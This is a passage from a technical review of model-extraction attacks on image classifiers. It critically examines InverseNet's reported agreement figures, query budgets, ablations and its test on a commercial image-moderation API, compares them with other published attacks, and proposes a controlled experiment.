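Thesia and Suthar may have changed the settings. Their victim started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and if the surrogate did too, it would have learned much faster than the surrogates in the other experiments. Without such an explanation, the 85.2% is not a credible measure of what DFME can do with 100,000 labels. The error, if it is one, makes DiMEx look worse at that budget, but it also makes DiMEx's claimed lead over GAN-based attacks at small budgets unreliable, because those figures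 come from the same runs. The comparison with Knockoff Nets is more reliable, because the hard-label agreement reported for Knockoff Nets, 55.2% after 10,000 queries and 79.2% after 100,000, is broadly in line with what Pal and colleagues measured for public photographs.

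## How closely the copies match the victim

Gong and colleagues tested InverseNet on three classifiers they had trained themselves and one commercial service. After 10,000 queries, the surrogate's predictions matched the victim's on 93.2% of test images for MNIST, 86.1% for GTSRB and 75.4% for CIFAR-10. These results are hard to judge because few published attacks were tested under the same conditions.

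### Agreement with the three simulated victims

All three victims used the same small network design, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. One was trained on 60,000 digits, one on 39,209 traffic signs and one on 50,000 photographs. Gong and colleagues measured agreement between victim and surrogate on at least 10,000 further images of each kind. The surrogate was a different convolutional network, CNN32, and the victims returned only hard labels. Gong and colleagues used 90% of each query budget on public images, split evenly between the coreset and high-confidence samples, and the remaining 10% on reconstructed inputs.

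| Queries | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| 20,000 | 94.2% | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| 30,000 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 78.6% |

The smallest of these query budgets is only a sixth to about a quarter of the number of images each victim trained on. The CIFAR-10 surrogate gained little from more queries and still disagreed with its victim on more than a fifth of the test images after 30,000 queries. The traffic-sign surrogate gained the most and ended up matching its victim as closely as the digit surrogate did. This is surprising if the match is mostly due to the reconstructed inputs, because ImageNet has almost nothing from which to reconstruct a particular speed-limit sign. The result fits better with the MAZE experiments, in which Kariyappa and colleagues copied a traffic-sign classifier quite well using only photographs of animals and vehicles.

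With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images would shift a figure like 75.4% by less than one percentage point in either direction. Training the same network twice can easily produce a larger difference, and *InverseNet* does not report how much its results vary across repeated runs.

Another experiment in InverseNet suggests that some unreported factor has a large effect on agreement. The attacker used 12,000 queries, with 4,000 each for the coreset, the high-confidence samples and the reconstructed inputs. Agreement was 89.28% on MNIST and 75.18% on GTSRB, which is 3.9 and 10.9 points lower than with 10,000 queries, despite the extra queries. The attacker had 500 fewer coreset images and 500 fewer high-confidence images than in the 10,000-query experiment. But on GTSRB, raising either number from 3,000 to 4,000 added only two or three points, so the missing images should account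 for roughly 2.5 points of the 10.9-point drop. InverseNet doesn't explain the rest. A lead of a few points over another attack is hard to trust when the same attack's results can differ this much between two experiments in one paper.

### The lead over earlier attacks

InverseNet's plots show it outperforming ActiveThief, Knockoff Nets and the Papernot method on every victim and at every budget, with all four attacks given the same number of queries. The lead is largest at small budgets. *InverseNet* gives no numbers for the three baselines, so the size of the lead can only be estimated from the plots.

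Published results for ActiveThief offer a rough check. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists the CIFAR-10 results of both attacks, and Pal and colleagues reported the other results themselves. The table compares agreement with hard labels when the surrogate has the victim's architecture. The ActiveThief figures at 20,000 queries are for its best selection rule.

| Victim | Queries | ActiveThief | InverseNet |
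|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20,000 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 20,000 | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 64.2% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 73.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 78.4% | 81.9% |

On CIFAR-10, InverseNet's lead shrinks from 11.5 points to under 4 as the query budget grows, which agrees with the plots. The lead also depends on the victim returning only labels. With confidence scores and 10,000 queries, InverseNet reaches 77.8% and ActiveThief 77.3%.

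On MNIST the order is reversed. Even random selection reached 95.9% in the experiments of Pal and colleagues, slightly more than InverseNet. Yet InverseNet's own plot shows it beating ActiveThief on MNIST at every budget, so ActiveThief must have done worse when Gong and colleagues ran it than when Pal and colleagues did. The choice of public images may explain the difference. Gong and colleagues gave every attack handwritten letters, while Pal and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which are far more varied, and found that less varied public images lower agreement. If so, the plot fairly compares attackers who have only letters. But a real attacker can also download ImageNet, and may do better with random photographs than with InverseNet and letters.

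### The surrogate's architecture

The figures above depend heavily on which network the attacker trains. Gong and colleagues repeated the attack with the victim's own architecture, with a deeper version of CNN32 called CNN42, and with ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network.

| Surrogate | MNIST, 10,000 queries | GTSRB, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
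| Victim's architecture | 94.34% | 87.42% | 75.7% | 81.94% |
| CNN32 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| CNN42 | 90.37% | 83.7% | 63.6% | 72.01% |
| ResNet18 | 90.52% | 83.93% | 64.3% | 71.04% |

More complex surrogates did worse on CIFAR-10, although InverseNet concludes that a complex surrogate works well when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. CNN42, which is CNN32 with a fourth block of layers, scored almost 12 points lower than CNN32. ResNet18 with 30,000 queries did worse than CNN32 with 10,000. Choosing CNN32 therefore gained about as many points as InverseNet's whole lead over ActiveThief at 10,000 queries, and an attacker using ResNet18 would have done no better than ActiveThief's published 64.2%.

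An attacker could try several architectures and keep the one that best predicts the victim's answers on images held back from training. Agreement on these images is a poor estimate of agreement on the victim's data if the two kinds of data differ. In one experiment in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the attacker used pictures from an image generator, and the surrogate agreed with its victim on 92.4% of held-back pictures but only 73.4% of real CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker might still be able to use held-back images to rank the architectures correctly, but InverseNet doesn't describe choosing an architecture this way.

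Liang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that architecture matters much less. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, they attacked commercial services that recognise emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. On the face services, four of the five network families they tried gave similar agreement, and only AlexNet, a 2012 design, did clearly worse. Making a ResNet deeper or wider changed agreement by less than 0.6 points. Their attacker had real photographs of faces and received complete scores, so even a large network had good examples to learn from. InverseNet's attacker had only labels for photographs of mostly unrelated things, and a large network may have overfitted to this data.

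Starting from a pretrained network can reverse the order. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained two surrogates on the same 10,000 generated images. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 73.4% agreement, while a smaller network trained from random weights reached 43.5%. When both trained on 10,000 of the victim's own training images, the gap shrank from 30 points to 10. The networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either size or pretraining. But the change in the gap suggests that pretraining helps most when the attacker's images are poor, as in InverseNet's setting.

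### The test on a commercial image-moderation service

Gong and colleagues also attacked an API from Alibaba Cloud that labels images as "porn", "sexy" or "normal". The API's documentation gave no details of the model or training data. The researchers downloaded 135,325 images from the internet to draw queries from and used ResNet18 as the surrogate. The surrogate's agreement with the API was 76.87% after 1,000 queries and 80.53% after 5,000.

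This attacker had a considerable advantage over the one in the simulated attacks. The downloaded images fell into five categories, three of them related to pornography, so many showed exactly what the API was built to recognise. The advantage is realistic, because the purpose of such a service is public and anyone can collect suitable images. However, the result barely tests InverseNet's main claim, which concerns an attacker who has no images from the victim's domain. InverseNet also states that the downloaded images did not overlap with the API's training data, but there was no way to check this.

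With only three labels, a constant guess of the API's most common one would agree with it on at least a third of the test images. Suppose that the five categories were the same size and the API labelled everything in the three pornography-related ones "porn". A constant guess would then score 60%. If $A$ is the surrogate's agreement and $b$ is the score of the constant guess, the surrogate has closed this share of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement:

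$$s = \frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

InverseNet doesn't report how often the API gave each label, so $b$ is unknown. The result changes greatly with its value.

| Score of a constant guess | Share of gap closed, 1,000 queries | Share of gap closed, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61% | 68% |
| 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 75% | 7% | 22% |

In the last row, the first surrogate would have learned almost nothing about the API. The problem hardly arises for the CIFAR-10 victim, because its ten classes are equally common and always guessing the same one would score about 10%.

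InverseNet reports no result for ActiveThief, Knockoff Nets or random queries on this API, so we cannot tell from this test whether the reconstructed inputs helped. A simple attack may have done as well. Liang and colleagues sent randomly chosen face photographs to a Microsoft service that recognised seven emotions, and trained a surrogate on its scores. The surrogate's agreement with the service was 77% with about 1,000 queries and 81% to 82% with about 4,000. These figures are very close to InverseNet's, although the services differ and scores are more informative than labels.

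The result also depends on where the test images come from, which InverseNet doesn't specify for the API. Liang and colleagues trained one surrogate of an Amazon emotion recognition service on a dataset in which people had posed with exaggerated expressions. It agreed with the service on 78% of other images from that dataset but only 34% of more natural photographs. If Gong and colleagues tested their surrogate on images from their own download, its agreement with the API could be quite different on the pictures that customers send.

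Agreement also varied between services. On the same collection of faces, Liang and colleagues reached about 84% agreement with Microsoft's service and 64% with Amazon's. Amazon's service had an extra emotion class, and the two companies presumably trained their models on different data. Results from one commercial API are therefore very limited evidence of how exposed such services are.

### Deciding which attacks are comparable

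In their survey of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues propose that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers have the same kind of data, receive the same kind of answer and know equally much about the victim's architecture. They distinguish four kinds of data, three kinds of answer (labels, scores, and explanations such as a map of the pixels that influenced a prediction), and whether or not the surrogate has the victim's architecture. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 categories. No category contains more than 11 attacks, and a quarter contain none.

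InverseNet's attacks on the simulated victims belong to the fullest category, in which the attacker has unrelated public images, sees only labels and trains a different architecture. ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets also belong there when they use only labels, so by this rule InverseNet is comparable with two of its three baselines. The third, the Papernot method, does not belong there because it starts from images like those the victim trained on. It was also designed to find adversarial examples rather than to reach high agreement. InverseNet's advantage over it on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence in InverseNet's favor.

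The table applies the survey's criteria to InverseNet and Black-Box Ripper, the attack by Bărbălău and colleagues that searches an image generator. It includes pretraining, the query budget and the measure of success, which the survey lists as details researchers should report but does not use to define its categories.

| Criterion | InverseNet, simulated victims | InverseNet, commercial API | Black-Box Ripper |
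|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | Handwritten letters or ImageNet | Images of the API's subject | Generated images |
| Victim's answers | Labels | Labels | Scores |
| Surrogate's architecture | Mostly different from the victim's | Victim's unknown | Same or different |
| Pretraining | Apparently none | Not stated | Image generator |
| Queries | 1,000 to 30,000 | 1,000 and 5,000 | No total reported |
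| Measure | Agreement | Agreement | Accuracy |

The two attacks differ in almost every respect, so their results don't show which is better. Testing both on the same victim with the same budget would not be enough either, because Black-Box Ripper needs scores to guide its search, while InverseNet mainly targets victims that return only labels.

#### Data and pretraining

The categories are not clear-cut, and two careful readers could easily put the same attack in different ones. ImageNet contains ships and trucks, so it isn't entirely unrelated to CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues count a public dataset as unrelated if more than half of its images are, so the share of related images can range from none to almost half. They also say that an attack uses no real data if the surrogate trains only on generated images, even if the generator learned from photographs. Black-Box Ripper fits this description,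 but they list it with the attacks that use unrelated photographs.

Pretraining is harder to check. Of the 47 papers in the survey, 29 don't say whether the surrogate started from a pretrained network, and only seven say whether the victim did. *InverseNet* contrasts its first surrogate, built from the victim's outputs on a coreset, with the pretrained networks used by nearly all earlier attacks, so its surrogates probably started from random weights. It doesn't say whether Knockoff Nets kept its usual pretrained network in the comparison. Removing that network would give the two attacks more equal starting points, but the plot would show a weaker version of Knockoff Nets than the one Orekondy and colleagues published.

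#### Query budgets

Comparing two attacks at the same query budget can be unfair when one needs far more queries than the other. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a surrogate with 81.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, compared with 12.57% for DisGUIDE, an attack that trains its own generator. DisGUIDE's result is little better than guessing among ten classes. Its generator needs far more queries to make useful images, so the comparison shows only that DisGUIDE is unsuitable for such a small budget. The paper also reports a harder test of its own attack, in which the rival attacks could use up to 500,000 queries.

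Researchers also count queries differently. The miscounting that Rosenthal and colleagues found in IDEAL is an extreme case, but even a correct count can leave out queries that an attacker would need to make. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets omit the queries used to choose training settings, and that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. A researcher can run an attack twenty times and report the best run, but a real attacker would have to make the queries for all twenty. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any images the victim labels for validation as part of the budget. InverseNet doesn't mention any queries for tuning or validation.

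To compare query budgets across tasks, the survey divides the number of queries by the number of images in the victim's training set. On CIFAR-10, InverseNet's 10,000 queries are 0.2 per training image, while the 20 million used by Truong and colleagues are 400 per image. *Attackers Can Do Better* estimates that Black-Box Ripper used more than 50,000, or over one per image. All of these may be more than many real attackers could send. According to a survey of practitioners that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, outsiders cannot query most deployed models at all, and some others allow fewer than 1,000 or even 100 queries, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. For services with such limits, InverseNet's results at 1,000 queries are more relevant than the ones it emphasises.

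#### Accuracy and the victim's mistakes

Bărbălău and colleagues measured Black-Box Ripper's accuracy but not how often the surrogate agreed with its victim. On CIFAR-10 the surrogate reached 79.0% accuracy and the victim 82.5%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 61.5% to 96.5% of images. InverseNet's 75.4% agreement falls within this range, so the published figures are not enough to determine which surrogate behaved more like its victim.

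InverseNet has the opposite gap, since it reports agreement but not the accuracy of its victims. Oliynyk and colleagues found in *Attackers Can Do Better* that this accuracy strongly affects the agreement an attacker can reach, because a surrogate copies a victim's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. Suppose that the victim is right on a share $a$ of the test images, and that the surrogate repeats a share $c$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Agreement is then

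$$A = a\,c + (1 - a)\,w$$

One victim had an accuracy of 93.61%. A surrogate with the same architecture, trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, reproduced 98.44% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.13% of its wrong ones, for an overall agreement of 93.5%. At the same rates, agreement with a victim that was 80% accurate would be only 83%, even though the surrogate copied the correct answers equally well.

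This makes InverseNet's 75.4% hard to interpret. Its victim was a small network, and small networks tend to be less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the larger ones in many later papers. If the victim's accuracy was around 80%, the surrogate may have captured most of what was easy to copy. If it was above 90%, the surrogate missed a lot. A surrogate can agree with its victim slightly more often than the victim is correct. One of Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogates agreed with a victim of 91.76% accuracy on 91.95% of images, although they suggest at one point that the victim's accuracy is a ceiling. The victim's accuracy is still an important part of any comparison, and reporting it would take one line.

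### Replications and later tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of InverseNet. Later papers repeat its results, sometimes with different numbers. Liang and colleagues, who didn't run the attack themselves, give its CIFAR-10 agreement with full scores and 10,000 queries as 81%, about three points higher than InverseNet reports. They did test ActiveThief's version of the greedy coreset rule that InverseNet starts with. On the Microsoft and Amazon emotion services, the rule beat random selection by less than one point at best, and at small budgets it usually did worse, by up to 1.4 points.

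Newer attacks reach higher agreement on CIFAR-10 than InverseNet with the same 10,000 hard-label queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.55% using pictures from a diffusion model and 85.95% using other photographs of the same ten classes. Both attacks had the pretrained ResNet-18 and chose queries by active learning. Without active learning, the generated pictures gave 73.4%, slightly less than InverseNet's 75.4%. Unlike InverseNet's attacker, theirs also had to know what the ten classes were. An owner should therefore expect more than 75% agreement from a well-informed attacker, but these results don't show that InverseNet's method is worse.

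There also seem to be no published extraction tests on commercial image APIs since mid-2025. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing attacks on real services, but note that copying a company's model may damage its intellectual property even when done for research. The results of such tests can also go out of date. Using stored answers from Microsoft's emotion service, Liang and colleagues found that its predictions on one dataset changed for about 4% of images between 2020 and 2021, and that agreement was almost six points higher for a surrogate trained on the newer answers. Microsoft has since withdrawn the service, so nobody can repeat that test.

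Researchers have continued to test extraction on simulated victims. The attacks in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* recovered "meaningful functional behavior" from the victim, a much weaker standard than close agreement, even though the attacker had limited query access and data very different from the victim's. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, reached over 98% agreement on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST using only labels. Their method tries to recover the victim's parameters instead of training a surrogate on its outputs. But their victims had only four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, so the owner of an ordinary image classifier can't infer from this result how close a copy could come.

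## How much of the gain comes from inversion

*InverseNet* attributes its lead over ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets to its reconstructed inputs, because those attacks send only public images. But 90% of InverseNet's queries are public images too. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker uses 4,500 for the coreset that trains the first surrogate, 4,500 for high-confidence samples and 1,000 for reconstructed inputs. The paper includes an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes.

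### The query ablation

The ablation starts with 4,000 queries in each part, then reduces one part in steps to 1,000 while the other two stay at 4,000. The table shows agreement with the victim at 1,000 and at 4,000 queries.

| Part raised from 1,000 to 4,000 queries | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreset images | 80.2% to 89.3% | 72.4% to 75.2% | 69.1% to 75.6% |
| High-confidence samples | 88.2% to 89.3% | 67.5% to 75.2% | 70.3% to 75.6% |
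| Reconstructed inputs | 89.4% to 89.3% | 75.6% to 75.2% | 74.6% to 75.6% |

Adding coreset images helped most on digits, adding high-confidence samples helped most on traffic signs, and adding reconstructed inputs made almost no difference on any victim. The first figure in each cell comes from a total of 9,000 queries, so these figures also compare three ways of dividing the same number of queries. The split with the fewest reconstructed inputs always did best, by 1.1 to 9.2 percentage points.

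Removing all the reconstructed inputs lowered agreement by about 2 points. *InverseNet* doesn't break this figure down by victim, and it tests no amounts between 0 and 1,000 reconstructed inputs. Another thousand public images would add roughly as much. Raising the coreset from 3,000 to 4,000 images added 3.8 points on MNIST, 2.1 on GTSRB and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, and the same increase in high-confidence samples added 0.0, 3.0 and 1.2 points, respectively.

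The gain from the reconstructed inputs is also a small part of InverseNet's lead over ActiveThief. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, InverseNet's agreement was about 11 points above the published figure for ActiveThief, and about 9 of those points would remain without the reconstructed inputs. InverseNet describes the contribution of these inputs as "limited" and recommends using most of the budget for the other two parts, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the inputs explain the lead.

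However, the ablation covers only budgets of 8,000 to 12,000 queries, and the lead is largest at small budgets. An attacker with 1,000 queries has only 450 coreset images, and reconstructed inputs might matter more at that budget.

### Quick saturation or more real images

One reading of the ablation is that inversion helps but its benefit runs out quickly. The first 1,000 reconstructed inputs for the CIFAR-10 victim are already 100 variations on each of ten pictures, so another 3,000 can add little new information for the surrogate. This saturation is expected if each picture is close to an average of the public images in its class. On this reading, inversion may also account for some of the gain from the other two parts, because the high-confidence samples train the decoder and the first surrogate selects those samples.

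The ablation partly supports the other reading, that most of the gain comes from well-chosen public images. Agreement rises with the number of public images, but every run chose them by the same two rules, so the ablation can't show that the choice helped. A run with 4,000 random images in place of the coreset or the high-confidence samples would have tested that. *InverseNet* did compare high-confidence selection with random selection, but only by the pixel error of the reconstructions.

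### How the high-confidence samples help

Which reading is right depends largely on how the high-confidence samples improve the surrogate. *InverseNet* describes using the victim's outputs on these samples only to train the decoder. If that is accurate, the samples can help the surrogate only through the reconstructed inputs, and the 7.7 points they add on GTSRB come from inversion. But the paper doesn't report the experiment needed to show this, which would train a surrogate directly on the same samples, without a decoder.

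The ablation gives some reason to doubt that the high-confidence samples work only through inversion. If they did, an attacker who sent no reconstructed inputs would gain nothing from them and would be left with the first surrogate. On GTSRB this attacker would reach about 73%, 2 points below the full attack. But an attacker who sent 4,000 reconstructed inputs from a decoder trained on only 1,000 samples reached 67.5%. Inversion with a poor decoder would therefore be almost 6 points worse than no inversion on GTSRB, and about 3 points worse on CIFAR-10.

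Bad reconstructions could do this much damage if training on them made the surrogate lose what it had learned from photographs. A simpler explanation is that the surrogate also trained on the high-confidence samples. Reducing those from 4,000 to 1,000 would then have removed 3,000 labelled photographs from its training data, while dropping the reconstructed inputs would have removed none. *InverseNet* doesn't mention training the surrogate on these samples.

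The decoder's pixel errors fit the simpler explanation slightly better. Extra samples reduced the error far more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where it hardly changed. If the samples helped only by improving the decoder, agreement should have risen most on MNIST, but it rose by 1.1 points there and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence, because the error measurements start at 5,000 samples and the ablation stops at 4,000.

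### The gap on traffic signs

The ablation's agreement on GTSRB is also far below the main result, at 75.6% against 86.1%. Both runs used 1,000 reconstructed inputs, so the number of reconstructed inputs doesn't explain the gap. The ablation used 4,000 coreset images and 4,000 high-confidence samples, while the main result used 4,500 of each.

The table estimates how much the 1,000 extra public images should add on each victim, using half the gain from the last thousand images of each kind.

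| | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, 9,000 queries | 89.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Estimate for 10,000 queries | 91.3% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| Main result, 10,000 queries | 93.2% | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Unexplained difference | 1.9 points | 8.0 points | −0.5 points |

The gap on traffic signs may exist because the ablation used a different victim model, a different training schedule or a coreset that happened to be poor. A different choice among InverseNet's four surrogate networks would not explain it, because even the worst of them reached 83.7% on GTSRB with 10,000 queries.

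Whatever the cause, the set-up that produced the "about 2 points" figure gave much lower agreement on traffic signs than the one used for the headline results. Reconstructed inputs might help more or less in the stronger set-up. The ablation is most useful for CIFAR-10, where it matches the main result.

### Other factors that change agreement

If the reconstructed inputs explain only a small part of the lead, the rest must come from other factors, several of which Oliynyk and colleagues measured in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained 180 surrogates, without inversion, against each of three CIFAR-10 victims that returned only labels. The results below all come from 10,000 queries to a ResNet-34 victim trained from random weights.

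| Change to the attack | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surrogate with random weights replaced by pretrained ResNet-18, generated pictures | 43.5% | 73.4% | 29.9 |
| Generated pictures replaced by photographs of the same ten classes | 73.4% | 84.7% | 11.3 |
| Those photographs replaced by the victim's training images | 84.7% | 91.0% | 6.3 |
| Random choice of generated pictures replaced by active learning | 73.4% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

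Each of these changes mattered more than InverseNet's reconstructed inputs. Active learning gave the least dependable gain. With 1,000 queries, it lowered agreement by 1.8 points on one victim, and Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on so few images can't yet be used to pick out other useful ones. Another technique, adding adversarial examples to the queries, changed agreement by between −3.8 and +2.8 points at 10,000 queries.

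InverseNet's comparison with earlier work includes an attack that sends unrelated photographs chosen by active learning and makes no reconstructions. That attack reached 74.1% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 labels and 80.7% with 20,000. InverseNet reached 75.4% with 10,000 and 77.3% with 20,000. The two attacks had different victims, so these figures don't rank them, but they show that an attack can reach InverseNet's level of agreement without inversion.

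#### The victim's own training

How the owner trained the victim can matter as much as anything the attacker does. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2024) studied victims built on foundation models, large networks pretrained on very broad data. The attacker sent 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, received only labels and used no inversion. The surrogate was ViT-L/16, a large pretrained vision transformer, and the attacker trained only its last layer.

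Agreement reached 94.3% when the CIFAR-10 victim was also a ViT-L/16 with only its last layer trained, compared with 73.2% for a ResNet-18 victim trained in the same way. Raj and Varma suggest that most of a foundation model's ability lies in the pretrained layers, which the attacker can download. The attacker then has to copy only the final layer, which contributes relatively little.

Part of the explanation is that a more accurate victim is easier to copy. When Raj and Varma trained every layer of the ResNet-18 victim instead of just the last, its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 96.5%. Agreement rose from 73.2% to 90.9%, almost the same as the 91.1% for a vision transformer trained throughout, although the attacker's queries, surrogate and budget had not changed. On harder tasks, the transformer victims remained easier to copy even after full training. For victims that recognised 67 kinds of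 indoor scene, agreement was 54.0% for the transformer and 41.3% for ResNet-18.

The change in the ResNet-18 victim's training accounted for 17.7 points, more than InverseNet's lead over ActiveThief on CIFAR-10. InverseNet's plots compare all the attacks on the same victims, so victim training can't explain that lead, but it could easily explain a lead over results from other papers.

However, a more accurate victim can be harder to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues trained their small surrogate from random weights on 45,000 generated pictures. It agreed with the ResNet-34 victim on 68.3% of test images when the victim was also trained from random weights, but on only 51.0% when the victim was a more accurate, pretrained ResNet-34. They conclude that an attacker does best by training the surrogate the same way as the victim.

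#### The victim as a labeller

Shafran and colleagues tested what the victim's answers contribute when the attacker already has suitable data. They gave the attacker part of the victim's CIFAR-10 training set and compared surrogates trained on the victim's confidence scores, on its labels alone and on the true labels. All three learned equally fast and reached nearly the same accuracy. The victim's answers were therefore a substitute for human annotation, which Shafran and colleagues point out can be cheaper. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs 2,000 to 2,400 dollars. An attack with 20 million queries would cost more than that if the price per query were above about a hundredth of a cent.

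The experiments measured accuracy rather than agreement with the victim. A surrogate trained on true labels does not learn the victim's mistakes, so it might match the victim less often than one trained on the victim's answers, even if both are equally accurate. Someone who wants a faithful copy may therefore still gain from using the victim's answers.

In the same experiments, 5,000 of the victim's training images gave a surrogate with 79.2% accuracy, and 25,000 gave 92.1%, compared with 95.5% for the victim. Adding queries from other sources helped an attacker with 500 training images a great deal, but helped one with 25,000 by at most 1.4 points.

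InverseNet's attacker has none of the victim's training images, so the finding about labels doesn't apply directly, but it shows that inversion would have to produce good substitutes for them. If reconstructed inputs were good substitutes, sending more of them should help considerably. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained their small surrogate on the victim's real training images, going from 1,000 to 5,000 images increased agreement from 51.0% to 73.6%. In InverseNet's ablation, going from 1,000 to 4,000 reconstructed inputs had no effect. That attacker already had 8,000 public images and so had less to gain, but there should still have been some visible improvement.

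### Surrogates trained on reconstructed inputs

A more direct way to judge reconstructed inputs is to train a surrogate on them alone. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) did this in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* to measure how much an inversion attack reveals. They reconstructed 50 images for each person a victim face classifier could recognise, trained a surrogate on those images, and tested it on the victim's real training photographs. The surrogate correctly identified 61.2% of the photographs when the victim covered 530 people and 59.8% when it covered 1,000.

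These results are impressive, since random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. But this attacker had the victim's parameters and a pretrained generator of realistic faces, while InverseNet's attacker has labels and a decoder.

The same experiments show that reconstructed images can become much less recognisable and remain almost as useful for training. When the victim was trained with BiDO, a defence against inversion, the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person fell from 94.3% to 45.4%, but the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the faces fell only from 61.2% to 59.3%.

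Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, use a similar measure to assess military image classifiers. They call it a test of model stealing, but their surrogate first trains on real images outside the victim's training set, then continues training on reconstructed ones.

For a victim that sorted military vehicles into five classes, this second step cut the surrogate's test accuracy from 69.8%, the same as the victim's, to 24.9%. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. Using a generator trained on the victim's own training images, which no ordinary attacker would have, raised the result only to 28.7%. The inversion method also needed the victim's parameters.

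Before the second step, the surrogate had put every reconstructed image in the intended class, so poor class labels don't explain the damage. Shumaker and colleagues conclude that this kind of check misses what the images really look like. On another dataset, they found that surrogates tended to get worse as the number of reconstructed images rose from 10 to 100 per class, which they attribute to overfitting. Both results suggest that InverseNet's last step could harm the surrogate, since it also continues training on reconstructed inputs, though InverseNet's attacker at least has the victim relabel them.

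*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports a chain of attacks on a nine-class tissue image classifier with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker queried the classifier with unrelated images and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. This surrogate reached 36.3% accuracy. The attacker then inverted a model and trained a second surrogate on the reconstructed inputs. The second surrogate reached 20.2%, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

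The survey describes the victim as the inverted model, but the accuracy it lists for that model is 36.3%, which is the first surrogate's. If the attacker did invert the first surrogate, the attack is realistic, since attackers always have the parameters of their own copy. But the reconstructed inputs could then reveal nothing about the victim that the surrogate hadn't already learned. The survey also gives two accuracies for the first surrogate, 40.2% in the text and 36.3% in the table.

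| Experiment | Access to the inverted model | Other resources | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, 530 faces | Parameters | Pretrained face generator | 61.2% on the victim's training images |
| Shumaker and colleagues, five vehicle classes | Parameters | Pretrained generator and real vehicle images | 24.9% on test images |
| *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, nine tissue classes | Probably the parameters of a surrogate | Unrelated images for the first surrogate | 20.2% on test images |

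The only surrogate that did well was trained using a strong generator and full access to an accurate victim. None of the three experiments compares a surrogate trained on public images with one trained on the same images plus reconstructed inputs, which is the comparison that matters for InverseNet.

### A controlled test

A fairly small experiment could settle how much inversion contributes. Every attacker would have the same victim, surrogate and 9,000 labelled public images, and they would differ only in the images they sent in 1,000 more queries. One attacker would send reconstructed inputs with InverseNet's usual alterations, and the others would each send one of the following.

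| Last 1,000 queries | Conclusion if the surrogate does equally well |
|---|---|
| Averages of the public images in each class, with the same alterations | The decoder adds nothing to simple averaging |
| Cropped, rotated and noisy copies of labelled public images | The gain comes from the alterations |
| Random samples from an image generator | Synthetic images help without inversion |
| More public images | Inversion is no better than ordinary queries |

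Computing the class averages takes no further queries, because the victim has already classified the images. The altered copies could also do well. Ye and colleagues suggest that augmented data may reduce overfitting by giving the surrogate more varied training samples.

Generator samples are also a strong baseline, as the CIFAR-10 result in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* suggests. For a fair comparison, the generator should be trained on the attacker's own public dataset, because a downloaded one may have been trained on millions of other photographs. *Black-Box Ripper* compared generator samples found by search with random ones, but the search used many more queries.

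The experiment should also be run once with pretrained surrogates and once with randomly initialized ones. In their survey of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues count pretrained weights as a form of attacker knowledge that earlier work overlooked, because the images used for pretraining may resemble the victim's training images. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned visual features of ships and trucks, so it may gain little from the blurred images of them that inversion produces.

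It should also compare surrogates that train directly on the high-confidence samples with surrogates that don't, to show whether those samples help only through the decoder. A further run that replaced those samples with random public images would separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of having more photographs.

Each version needs several runs, because the effect in question is only about 2 points. If single results vary with a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

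$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

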